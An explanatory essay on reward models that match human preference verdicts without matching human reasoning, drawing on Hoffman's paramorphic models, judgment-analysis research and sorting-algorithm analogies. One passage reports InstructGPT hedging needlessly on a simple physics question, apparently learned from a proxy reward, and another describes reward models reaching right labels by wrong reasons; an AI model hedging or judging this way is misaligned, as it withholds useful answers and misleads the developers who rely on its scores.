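# When a learned model of human preference matches people's judgments but not their reasoning

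## What does it mean to match a person's judgments without matching their reasoning?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. AI developers train it on recorded human choices, then use its scores to train other systems, mainly chatbots. The model can agree with its human evaluators on nearly every recorded case and still reach its judgments in a different way. Psychologists met the same problem when they fitted equations to clinicians' judgments. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Paul Hoffman (1960) called these equations paramorphic, meaning that they predict a person's judgments but don't necessarily reproduce the process behind them.

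*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to a question about the main causes of the French Revolution. Answer A lists economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of France's part in the American Revolution. Answer B attributes the revolution mainly to the weakness of Louis XVI. A human evaluator preferred A because B contains historical inaccuracies. The reward model also picked A, but in the assessment it wrote before its verdict, it rated both answers factually correct and favoured A for its better structure.

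A record of choices would show perfect agreement here. Now suppose that B kept its errors but had the tidier structure. An evaluator who checks the facts would still choose A, while a model that goes by structure would switch to B. (Whether this model really goes by structure is a further question, since a written assessment need not be what produced the verdict.)

### Training on comparisons and demonstrations

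To build a reward model, developers first collect comparisons, in which an evaluator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, describes an influential early case. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each pair of answers in a ranking counts as one comparison, so ranking four answers yields six comparisons and ranking nine yields 36.

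The reward model itself is usually a language model with a new final layer. Where the original network would produce a next word, the altered one produces a single number, the score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these scores to choices. In the derivation that Lambert (2025) gives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, every item has a positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths:

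P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, and leaving out the prompt for brevity, turns this into a function of the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding ten to every score doesn't change any prediction.

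Training then adjusts the model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the algorithm computes a loss, −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer has the higher score. The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and about 1.31 if it trails by one point. The algorithm gradually changes the model's weights to reduce the average loss. OpenAI's researchers trained a model this way with comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

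This loss does not take evaluators' reasons into account. One evaluator may have checked a date and another may have liked the tone, but the record holds only the prompt, the two answers and the choice. Two reward models that produce the same score differences have the same loss, even if they rely on different features of the answers. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes human preferences as dependent on context, able to drift during labeling, and made up of many dimensions that the method reduces to one number. A high score therefore does not show how much of it came from accuracy and how much from style.

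Judged only by its verdicts, the method works about as well as disagreement among the evaluators allows. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. To test their reward models, the researchers split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and held out the fifth. Label accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model picked the answer the labeler preferred, was 72.4% for labelers whose choices were used in training and 69.6% for the held-out group. That is a real achievement, but it doesn't show how the models reached their choices.

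Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the scores to train a system. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to choose between pairs of short clips of a system playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. The system learned these tasks with human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. When RLHF is applied to a chatbot, the chatbot, called the policy, produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's version lowers the score as the policy's output moves away from that of the model it started from. Some restraint of this kind is necessary because, as Lambert puts it, the reward is "at best a proxy objective". RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot, along with imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning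 on tasks with checkable results.

The policy receives scores without the evaluators' reasons, so a mismatch in the reward model can pass into the policy's behaviour. InstructGPT may be an example. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the many factors involved. OpenAI's researchers suspected that this happened because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. The labelers may then have favoured answers that hedge, and the reward model may have learned to give hedging high scores whether or not it was warranted. If so, the policy learned to hedge even where the labelers' reason for valuing it didn't apply.

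A generative reward model, like the one in the French Revolution example, writes an assessment before giving its verdict. Developers commonly train it by reinforcement learning also. It receives a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the human label and 0 when it does not, whatever the assessment says. Wang and colleagues contrast this with mathematics, where a correct answer is good evidence of sound reasoning because so many wrong answers are possible. A comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a model can often reach the right one with a poor argument. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes reward models that predict the right label for the wrong reasons.

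Developers already use this design. NVIDIA's researchers trained a generative reward model on human comparisons for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), citing earlier findings that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. The generative reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) works through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 suggest that developers increasingly build written criteria into training. The survey also reports that DeepSeek-V4's developers use a generative reward model for tasks whose results are hard to verify. A written criterion specifies what a model should attend to, but developers still have to test whether the model's verdicts depend on it.

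An imitation learner skips the scoring and copies what an expert did. OpenAI's researchers used imitation as the first step of their procedure. Labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to reproduce them. At each position in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the algorithm raises the probability of the token the labeler wrote. Lambert contrasts this with RLHF, which works on whole answers and conveys that one is better than another without fixing the exact text. Engineers also use imitation to train robots and driving systems from records of how a human operated the controls. In both cases, the training data omits much of what the expert did along the way. A labeler may have looked up a fact or discarded a first draft as misleading, and none of that reaches the learner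 unless it shows in the final text.

### Hoffman's paramorphic models

Hoffman, who worked at the Oregon Research Institute, was interested in clinicians who read a patient's test scores and biographical details and arrive at a judgment. He wanted to study this process rigorously, and he saw little prospect of doing so by asking clinicians to look inward, since no one could check the results. Electrical measurements of the brain had so far explained little about thinking. What remained was the relation between the information that went in and the judgment that came out. Hoffman proposed to describe it by an equation, in the simplest case a weighted sum:

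J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ

Here J is the judgment, each X is a piece of information such as a test score, and each A is the weight that best fits that judge's record. Hoffman fitted such equations to the judgments of people who rated others' intelligence or sociability from numerical profiles. He said that an equation "describes" the judge when it predicts the judgments well, but he warned that even if the prediction were perfect, "one cannot conclude that the mental process has been 'discovered'".

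His reason was that different equations can predict equally well. Suppose that the first of these two formulas predicts a judge's ratings from two pieces of information, X and Y, with 95% accuracy:

J = X + Y

J = +√(X² + Y² + 2XY)

The expression under the root is (X + Y)² multiplied out, so the second formula should do exactly as well as the first. If X = 2 and Y = 3, the first formula adds them to get 5. The second reaches the same answer by very different steps. It adds 4 and 9 (the squares of X and Y) to 12 (twice the product of X and Y), then takes the square root of the total, 25. Hoffman concluded that an investigator has no more reason to say that the judge is "using" one formula than the other, and that choosing between them would take a different kind of evidence.

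Hoffman treated the two formulas as equal without qualification, and they are not quite equal. The positive root of a squared number is that number without its sign. The formulas therefore agree whenever X + Y is zero or more, and part company below zero:

| X | Y | X + Y | +√(X² + Y² + 2XY) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| −4 | 1 | −3 | 3 |

Suppose that X and Y measure how far a patient stands above or below average on two tests. The first formula rates the patient in the last row three points below average, and the second rates that patient three points above. If a psychologist's sample contained only patients whose sums were zero or more, both formulas would fit equally well, and adding another thousand such patients would not help distinguish the formulas.

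The slip makes the example more useful because it separates a difference in steps from a difference in answers. As long as the sums are zero or above, the two formulas reach the same answers by different steps, and nobody who looks only at the answers will notice the difference or have reason to care about it. When the sums fall below zero, the answers differ too. A mismatch in reasoning affects behaviour only in cases where the two ways of reasoning give different results, and whether such cases exist depends on the range of cases considered.

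Hoffman took his term from mineralogy. A chemist who finds that two crystals are both calcium carbonate, CaCO₃, has described them correctly and can use the formula to predict the results of many other chemical tests. But a mineralogist who measures their hardness and optical properties may find that one is calcite and the other aragonite, which have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures. Aragonite can change into calcite over time, and mineralogists call the resulting calcite a paramorph of the aragonite. For Hoffman, an equation fitted to a judge resembles the chemical formula. It accounts for some properties of the judge but not others, and the investigator does not know "how completely or how accurately the underlying process has been represented".

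This definition concerns what an investigator can justifiably claim. A paramorphic model might go through the same steps as the judge. The stronger claim that it goes through different steps needs separate evidence, such as an assessment describing a faulty answer as factually correct.

Hoffman did not think paramorphic models were defective, because he held that a scientific model need not resemble what actually happens inside the organism, so long as it predicted well and led to testable consequences. That was a reasonable position for someone who wanted to describe and compare clinicians. It is harder for AI developers to accept, because they rely on a reward model's scores in place of evaluators' judgments for answers that no evaluator has read.

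### Verdicts, cues and steps

Saying that a model "matches human judgment" can mean that it predicts people's verdicts, uses the same cues as they do, or combines those cues by the same steps. A cue is any feature of a case that a judge or a model may use, such as an answer's length or accuracy. These claims need different evidence, and much confusion comes from treating evidence that a model predicts verdicts as evidence for the other two claims.

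The claim that a model matches people's judgments is incomplete unless it specifies the cases and the measure. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people and a model rated the same moral scenarios. Their average ratings correlated almost perfectly, but the model's ratings differed from the human averages on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range. Correlation depends on the order and relative spacing of the ratings, so it can be nearly perfect even when the ratings themselves are wrong. Such a model may be good enough for choosing the better of two answers, but its ratings would mislead anyone who wanted to know how strongly people objected to something.

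A model and a person can reach the same verdicts by relying on different cues, because those cues often occur together. Accurate answers are often also well organised, since a writer who knows the subject is likely to do both things well. A model that responds to organisation will therefore reliably predict the choices of a person who responds to accuracy, as long as the two occur together. Researchers can tell which cue a judge responds to by changing one while holding the other fixed, for example by inserting a false date into an otherwise unchanged answer. The cues may also lie in how a judge interprets a situation. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* starts from the possibility that a model ranks people's characters in the same order as human observers do but attributes different motives to them.

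A person and a model can use the same cues but combine them differently. For example, an evaluator might mark each answer out of ten for accuracy and for structure, and always prefer the more accurate answer, using structure only to break ties. A reward model might use the same two marks but score each answer as three times accuracy plus structure. If one answer gets 9 for accuracy and 5 for structure, and another gets 6 for both, the model's totals are 32 and 24, and both judges choose the first answer. If the first answer instead gets 9 and 2, and the second gets 8 and 9, the evaluator still chooses the first because it is more accurate, but the model's totals are 29 and 33, so it chooses the second. An experiment that tested only whether accuracy and structure mattered to each judge would not reveal this difference, because both cues matter to both judges.

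A model that applied an evaluator's exact steps to the same cues would reach the same verdicts on every case, including cases unlike any in the record. But a model can match the recorded verdicts while using different cues, different steps, or both. Philosophers disagree about how finely to divide a process into steps before calling two processes the same. The evaluator and the reward model in the example differ under any reasonable division, but a person and a neural network will always differ if the division is fine enough.

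This raises two questions about AI systems that learn from human judgments. The first is whether learned preference models are paramorphic. In Hoffman's sense, every model is paramorphic at first, when developers know only its label accuracy, so the question is whether other evidence can show that the model uses the same cues or steps as people, or different ones. The second is what a paramorphic model implies for cases unlike its training data. Hoffman's two formulas give a reason to keep these questions separate, because they use different steps for every patient but disagree only about patients whose scores add up to less than zero.

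## What did psychologists learn from fitting equations to human judges?

Hoffman's equations belong to a line of research called judgment analysis. Its earliest known example dates from 1923, when Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, suggested using equations to find out what was on a corn judge's mind, as Dawes recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In this kind of study, an investigator describes a hundred or so cases using the same few numerical cues and asks one judge to rate them. A statistical method called multiple regression then gives each cue a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum of the cues comes as close as possible to the judge's ratings. If the ratings rise steeply with a patient's anxiety score and barely change with age, anxiety gets a large weight and age a small one.

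Reward modeling takes the same approach on a far larger scale, but a regression has only a handful of weights that anyone can read. Judgment analysts therefore had a much easier time than AI developers inferring reasons from verdicts, but they still had trouble.

Hoffman insisted on numerical cues because, once a clinician has also met the patient, nobody can tell which information went into the judgment. The drawback is that judges work from profiles on paper, though this seems to matter little in some fields. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) describes a comparison in which rheumatologists judged patients in the clinic and, some weeks later, judged the same observations on paper. A typical doctor's two sets of judgments had a correlation of .9, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that one set predicts the other perfectly. The match was weaker for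 ear infections.

### Hoffman's judges

Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each. Several days later they rated the same profiles again, which let Hoffman measure how closely each judge's two sets of ratings agreed.

| | Judge 15 | Judge 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the weighted sum and the ratings | .948 | .829 |
| Correlation between the first and second ratings | .876 | .836 |
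| Fit after allowing for the judge's inconsistency | just over 1 | .907 |

The last row, which matters most, corrects each fit for the judge's inconsistency. No equation can predict the part of a rating that changes at random from one day to the next, so Hoffman divided each fit by the square root of the judge's self-agreement. For Judge 15 the result was slightly above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation and reflects error in the estimates. In practice, the weighted sum captured all the predictable variation in Judge 15's ratings. For Judge 18 the corrected correlation was .907. Squaring it shows that the weighted sum accounted for 82.3% of the steady variation in Judge 18's ratings, so the other 17.7% came from something else.

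Hoffman also asked each judge to divide 100 points among the nine pieces of information according to their importance. Judge 18's points agreed closely with the fitted weights. Judge 15's differed substantially from the fitted weights for three of the nine, even though Judge 15 was the one whose ratings almost exactly matched a weighted sum.

A third case came from a doctoral student, H. T. Martin, who interviewed counselling psychologists who had rated people's sociability from eight personality scales. One, whom Hoffman calls Psychologist D, said he looked for an overall pattern. For a high rating, he wanted at least two of exhibitionism, dominance and heterosexuality to be well above average, and abasement to be average or low. He considered change and affiliation only together, and only when both were very high or very low.

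Hoffman turned this account into an equation. He multiplied the paired scales together and transformed the scores so that those near the average counted for little and extreme ones for a lot. The equation's predictions correlated at .88 with D's ratings. A plain weighted sum, which left out the patterns D had described, correlated at .91. D had also given the two paired terms more importance than their fitted weights showed, and Hoffman wondered whether people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

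He admitted that this was reckless on the evidence of one psychologist. Caution is also needed because the .88 depends as much on how Hoffman translated D's description into an equation as on the description itself. Multiplying two scores only roughly captures "only when both are extreme", so D may have described his method correctly even if the equation was wrong.

### Brunswik's lens model

So far the equations describe judges without asking whether their judgments are right. The psychologist Egon Brunswik offered a framework that includes the truth as well, and in 1964 several researchers gave it a mathematical form. Suppose that a doctor estimates how severe a disease is and that a later test establishes the real severity. An investigator fits one weighted sum of the cues to the doctor's judgments and another weighted sum of the same cues to the test results. The cues stand between the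 doctor and the disease like a lens, and the lens model equation splits the doctor's accuracy into parts:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ, called achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the truth and the sum fitted to it. It is low when these cues are a poor guide to the disease.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judgments and the sum fitted to them. Hoffman's .948 and .829 are values of Rₛ.
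- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two sums. It is 1 when the doctor weights the cues in the proportions that best predict the disease.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero when the doctor picks up something real that both sums miss, such as an unrecorded symptom or a telling combination of cues.

For a doctor with G = .9, Rₑ = .8 and Rₛ = .8, achievement is .9 × .8 × .8 = .576 if C is zero. If the doctor also notices something that the sums leave out, so that C is .2, the second term adds .2 × .6 × .6 = .072, and achievement rises to .648.

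In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) collected these statistics from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. Achievement averaged .55 and Rₑ averaged .79. G averaged .81, so people weighted cues in roughly the right proportions, and Rₛ averaged .80, so they followed a weighted sum fairly closely. G averaged .88 in tasks with two or three cues but .71 in tasks with more.

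C averaged only .05, which might suggest that judges rarely know anything the sums leave out. But many experiments did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero for those. It was also higher, at .13, when judges had to find or assess the cues for themselves than when the experimenter supplied them (.03). An evaluator comparing two chatbot answers is closer to the first situation. (Researchers have since applied the same equation to language models.)

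Psychologists often call Rₛ consistency, but a judge can score low on it either by being erratic or by consistently applying a non-additive rule. Only repeated ratings like Hoffman's can distinguish the two.

### When a model of the judge beats the judge

If the weighted sum fitted to the doctor's judgments replaces the doctor in the example, Rₛ becomes 1, because the sum follows itself perfectly. The second term disappears, and achievement is G × Rₑ, or .72, compared with the doctor's .576. The equation predicts the truth better than the doctor does, even though it was fitted only to the doctor's judgments. Psychologists call this bootstrapping. Across Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks, the average estimate was .64 for the models and .55 for the people. A judge predicts better than the sum only by knowing enough that the sum misses, which in the example would require C to exceed .4.

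In 1970, Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. Dawes reports that for 26 of them, a model fitted to the psychologist's own judgments was more accurate than the psychologist. In another study, 80 graduate students predicted other students' grades, and the models were more accurate than all 80.

Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, explained this result in 1971 by arguing that the equation removes noise. A judge may apply sound principles badly because of tiredness, a headache or the strength of the last few applications, and the equation keeps the principles without these influences. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) retracted this explanation, writing "I was wrong". He had asked an assistant to write a program that drew the weights at random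 and fixed only their direction, so that a higher exam score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. The program built 10,000 such weighted sums for each task. The table gives average correlations with the truth, including those for a fifth task in which people estimated values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
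|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

Dawes concluded that random weights outperform weights taken from experts. They do in three rows, but in the first row the two are almost level, and for the ellipses the models of the judges do better, so an expert's weights sometimes reflect knowledge. Still, much of the benefit of bootstrapping evidently came from using any weighted sum in which every cue counted in the right direction.

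Weights matter so little because sums with quite different weights tend to rank cases in much the same order. Put two cues X and Y on the same scale, and compare X + 2Y with 2X + Y, which reverses their importance. The two sums correlate at .80 if the cues are uncorrelated, and at about .93 if the cues correlate at .5, as exam scores and grades might. Statisticians call this a flat maximum because accuracy hardly changes near the best weights. Equal weights can even beat weights that regression has estimated from the actual outcomes, because regression needs some 15 or 20 cases per cue to give stable enough estimates. On the Oregon faculty ratings, equal weights scored .48 and regression .38 when tested on new students.

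The flat maximum depends on how the cues correlate. If X and Y correlate at −.5, the two sums above correlate at only .50, and if X and Y correlate at −.8, the sums don't correlate at all. So weights matter a great deal when cues are negatively correlated, as low cost and high quality often are. The method also needs each cue to predict the outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the other cues, and somebody has to choose the cues and know their direction. Dawes thought that this was where human expertise lay. He cites a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

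Dawes knew of only one published study in which the models failed to beat the judges. In it, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms on average, and the models fitted to their judgments about 72%. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, was right about 80%. Some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat their officers. So the original result may have owed more to how the researcher scaled the ratios than to the officers' skill. All these comparisons also gave the judge and the equation the same information, so a loan officer who had additional information, such as that a firm's main customer had just left, could still have done better than the equation.

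### Good fit as weak evidence of process

In 1979 Dawes explained "paramorphic" to mean that judges do not compute a weighted sum in their heads. Hoffman had left that question open, and how well an equation fits their judgments can't show whether they do.

In the ellipse experiment, the experimenters set each value by the formula ij + jk + ik, where the letters stand for the ellipse's size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term is a product, so the effect of each feature depends on the other two. Yet an equally weighted sum of the three features correlated at .97 with the values. If someone had learned the formula and applied it without error, a researcher using regression would have described that person as adding the features.

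This happens quite generally because, as Dawes explains, a weighted sum comes close to any rule under which more of a cue always moves the judgment in the same direction. Measurement error makes the match even closer by smoothing out sharp thresholds. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review of the field, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977) concluded that the linearity researchers kept finding might be a property of linear models rather than of human judgment.

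Researchers fitted several kinds of equation and kept the one with the highest correlation, but they got conflicting results. A multiplicative equation fit best for 32 of 37 people rating jobs, while a weighted sum fit best for all of Goldberg's 29 clinicians. In *The Devil Rides Again*, Birnbaum (1973) used two invented sets of data to show that this method can pick the wrong equation.

In the first set, imaginary ratings of neuroticism follow a multiplicative rule exactly. When the first test score is 1, raising the second score from 1 to 3 lifts the rating from 15 to 25. When the first score is 8, the same change lowers the rating from 36 to 32. No weighted sum can reproduce this reversal, because raising a cue always moves the sum in the same direction. The best weighted sum still correlated at .930 with the ratings, while the multiplicative equation that researchers were using reached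 only .899, because it multiplied the raw scores and the true rule multiplied their differences from 6 and 4. In the second set, the rating is a sum in which each doubling of a cue adds one point. The weighted sum of the raw values correlated at .933 with these ratings, and the multiplicative equation reached .998 even though the true rule was additive.

Both data sets were free of error, and the competing equations had the same number of adjustable parameters. Norman Anderson and James Shanteau later called arguing from a high correlation to a claim about process "weak inference". Anderson proposed instead to have judges rate every combination of the levels of two cues, and to plot the ratings. If the judge adds the cues, the lines for different levels of the second cue run parallel. If the lines cross, no equation that only adds the two cues can be correct, however highly it correlates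 with the ratings.

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, used a design of this kind with two stockbrokers. Each rated 128 imaginary companies described by 11 factors, such as dividend yield and the trend in profit margins. The separate effects of single factors accounted for 72% of the variance in Broker A's ratings and 80% in Broker B's. Combinations of factors added only 7% and 5%, but when Slovic measured how far the average ratings moved, combinations made up 27% of all effects for Broker A and 19% for Broker B. In one combination, Broker A counted a high dividend yield in a company's favour when its profit margins were falling and against it when they were rising. His reason was that a company with good prospects usually puts its money into growth, so a large dividend alongside rising margins suggests that growth may be limited. An equation without combinations would have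 fitted his ratings well overall, but its errors would have fallen on the companies where he changed how he counted a factor.

In *Intuitive Numerical Prediction*, Birnbaum (1976) then tested the additive equation on real people, and it failed. He trained 53 students to predict a number on the back of a card from a cue on the front. Some cues were weak (correlating at .447 with the number) and others strong (.894). The students then made predictions from two cues at once, without feedback, knowing that the cues were independent. A weighted sum correlated at .984 with their average predictions, whether the second cue was weak or strong. But if the students had been adding the cues, the weight of the first cue, which was always weak, would have been the same in both cases. It was .0637 beside another weak cue and .0353 beside a strong one.

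An average behaves differently, because each cue's share shrinks as more weight goes elsewhere. Birnbaum's best estimates gave a weak cue a weight of 1.64, a strong cue 5.21, and the student's starting guess 1. A weak cue's share of the prediction is then:

- alone: 1.64 / (1 + 1.64) = 62%
- beside another weak cue: 1.64 / (1 + 1.64 + 1.64) = 38%
- beside a strong cue: 1.64 / (1 + 1.64 + 5.21) = 21%

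The fall from 38% to 21% is almost exactly proportional to the fall in the regression weights. The averaging model's correlation with the students' predictions was .995, hardly better than the adding model's. Changing the available cues distinguished the two models. An investigator who had studied only pairs of weak cues would have concluded that the students added cues with nearly ideal weights, and would have been wrong about their predictions when they had only one cue or a better second one.

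Even when adding is a fair description, the weights may mislead. Hoffman gave the example of a cue that does not correlate with the judgments at all. The first cue correlates at .400 with the judgments, the second at .000, and the two cues correlate at .707 with each other. Regression gives the first cue a weight of .800 and the second −.566:

β₁ = (.400 − .000 × .707) / (1 − .707²) = .800

β₂ = (.000 − .400 × .707) / (1 − .707²) = −.566

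The second cue is what statisticians call a suppressor. Hoffman pointed out that the cue would get this weight even if the judge had never seen it.

To see how, suppose that a test's total score is made up equally of two unrelated scores, verbal and speed. A judge looks only at the verbal score, and the judgments correlate .566 with it. The investigator has the total and speed scores but not the verbal score. These conditions produce exactly Hoffman's three correlations. The regression recovers the verbal score by subtracting speed from the total, so its negative weight on speed does not reflect any opinion the judge holds about speed.

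To fix this, Hoffman multiplied each weight by that cue's correlation with the judgments and divided by the equation's squared multiple correlation. The first cue then gets 1.000 and the second, speed, gets .000. That zero is correct for the judge who saw only the verbal score. But a different judge might see the total and the speed score and deliberately mark fast candidates down to correct for their speed. Hoffman's formula would wrongly give speed a zero for that judge too if the three correlations were the same, as they could be, and the investigator could not tell from them which kind of judge had made the judgments.

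Some rules that fit well involve no weighing. A person using "take the best" to choose between two options looks at the most predictive cue first, chooses the option it favours, and moves on to the next cue only if it favours neither. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, report that in a series of real data sets this rule predicted the truth on new cases better than multiple regression did. They also used calculation and simulation to compare five rules, including weighted sums, equal weights and take the best. Sensible rules usually made the same choice, but they disagreed in between 8% and 30% of cases. A record of someone's choices therefore consists mostly of cases that fit several rules equally well, and an investigator may have to look for the cases that could distinguish them.

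### Process tracing

Researchers can also study how people decide by observing them as they do it, which is called process tracing. They record people's eye movements, ask them to think aloud, or hide each piece of information in an envelope and note which envelopes people open and in what order. Benjamin Kleinmuntz recorded clinicians thinking aloud as they made diagnoses and turned the transcripts into computer programs that followed a branching series of questions.

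The studies that Slovic and colleagues reviewed suggest that people often make a single choice in stages. They first compare many options on one attribute and throw out those that fall short. When only a few are left, they weigh advantages against disadvantages. Someone looking for a flat might rule out everything above a certain rent and then trade size against location. A weighted sum with a large penalty for rent would predict most of that person's choices, but it would also let a big enough flat make up for any rent.

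It is unclear whether models built from what people say predict better than equations. Psychologist D's description did slightly worse than a plain sum. Larcker and colleagues found the opposite when 31 people made buy or no-buy decisions on 45 stocks, each described by six cues. They built one model of each person from a regression and another from the person's own account after the task, and the second reproduced the decisions better. The two models also gave related estimates of each cue's importance. The results may differ because Hoffman forced D's account into an equation.

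Hillel Einhorn, Don Kleinmuntz and Benjamin Kleinmuntz replied in 1979 that researchers need not choose between the two approaches, since each captures part of judgment. On this view, which Hogarth and Karelaia adopt, a linear equation is a higher-level summary that several different processes can share. This is a good defence of using equations to describe judges, but it also supports Hoffman's point, because someone with only the summary can't tell which process produced it. The flat-hunter's case shows that those processes can lead to different judgments when an option is extreme.

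### How well judges know their own weights

The weights judges say they use have often described their judgments less well than fitted weights have. Kirwan and colleagues describe work in which equations fitted to rheumatologists' judgments explained 88% of the variance in how they judged new patients. The doctors' own descriptions of their policies explained 34%, even though the doctors gave them after making all their judgments. Kirwan and colleagues add that the weights doctors state may do no better than equal weights.

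Stated policies can also hide disagreement. Two rheumatologists who shared the same patients gave similar accounts of how they assessed disease severity, but the equation fitted to one doctor's judgments put great weight on the patient's own overall assessment, while the other doctor's equation ignored it. In a study of two doctors diagnosing ear infections, the doctors' stated policies implied that they would agree on 80% of cases, but the models of their actual judgments agreed on only 58%.

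Because of the flat maximum, very different weights can fit a judge's decisions nearly as well, so a gap between stated and fitted weights may come from the equation rather than from the judge's lack of self-knowledge. This explanation works best when only weights are compared, as with Judge 15. It doesn't explain the rheumatologists' 34%, which measures how well the stated policies predicted the doctors' judgments, though doctors may find it hard to put even a sound policy into numbers.

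The result can also depend on how importance is measured. Slovic's two stockbrokers each divided 100 points among the 11 factors. When he measured a factor's importance by how far it moved the average rating, Broker A's points came extremely close and Broker B's were less accurate. When he used shares of variance, neither broker's points matched. Slovic preferred the first measure for this reason, arguing that experts ought to have some insight into their own weighting. They may have that insight, but a measure chosen because it agrees with experts can't then be used as evidence that they do.

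Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued from six experiments that people are largely unaware of what influences their judgments, and that researchers who rely on introspective reports would do better to theorize without collecting them. Slovic and colleagues thought this argument was important but possibly overstated, because studies of choice had often checked people's reports against other evidence, and that evidence had supported them.

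Fitted weights can be useful to judges even if nobody knows whether they describe a mental process. Kirwan and colleagues report on two clinicians who wanted to agree on which patients to admit to a trial. Their judgments of 90 patients described on paper correlated at .63. After they discussed their decisions in detail for an hour, the correlation on new cases was .64. They then saw graphs of the weights in both their equations and talked for another hour, and the correlation reached .76. This was one pair of doctors, and the second hour of talk may have helped by itself. But the equations at least showed them where their judgments differed, which they apparently had not learned from an hour of explaining their decisions to each other.

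## When do two systems that give the same answers count as the same?

Equations predicted many judges well, but whether an equation and a judge work in the same way depends on what "the same" means. Several standards are possible, some much stricter than others. Three ways of sorting a list of whole numbers from smallest to largest show how the standards differ:

- Insertion takes the numbers one at a time and moves each one left until it reaches its place among those already in order.
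- Selection finds the smallest remaining number, moves it to the front of the unsorted part, and repeats.
- Text sorting works like insertion but uses dictionary order, going character by character from the left. So 100 comes before 20, because 1 comes before 2.

### A ladder of sameness

The least demanding standard is that two systems give the same answers on a finite test. An insertion sort that compares numbers by value and a sort that compares them as text will give identical results on a thousand lists of two-digit numbers, because numerical order and dictionary order differ only when the numbers have different lengths.

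Average agreement over a distribution weights each list by how often a source produces it. Suppose that one in 200 of a shop's price lists contains a pair such as 20 and 100. Insertion and text sorting then agree on 99.5% of the shop's lists. At another shop, where most lists contain such a pair, the two procedures usually disagree.

If two systems must agree on every possible input to count as the same, a program that sorts numbers as text doesn't match one that sorts them by value. Insertion sort and selection sort do count as the same, since both put any list of numbers in order, but only if the sorted list is the only output considered. On a list of 1,000 numbers that is already in order, insertion sort makes 999 comparisons and selection sort makes 499,500, so anyone who timed them could tell them apart.

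A stricter standard requires the two systems to agree when someone alters their intermediate steps. In the table, someone swaps the first two numbers after each procedure's first step, then lets the procedure continue as usual.

| | Insertion | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 3, 1 |
| After the first step | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| After the swap | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 4, 1, 2, 3 |
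| Final result | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 4, 1, 2, 3 |

The results differ because at this point insertion sort depends on the first two numbers being in order, while selection sort depends on the first number being the smallest.

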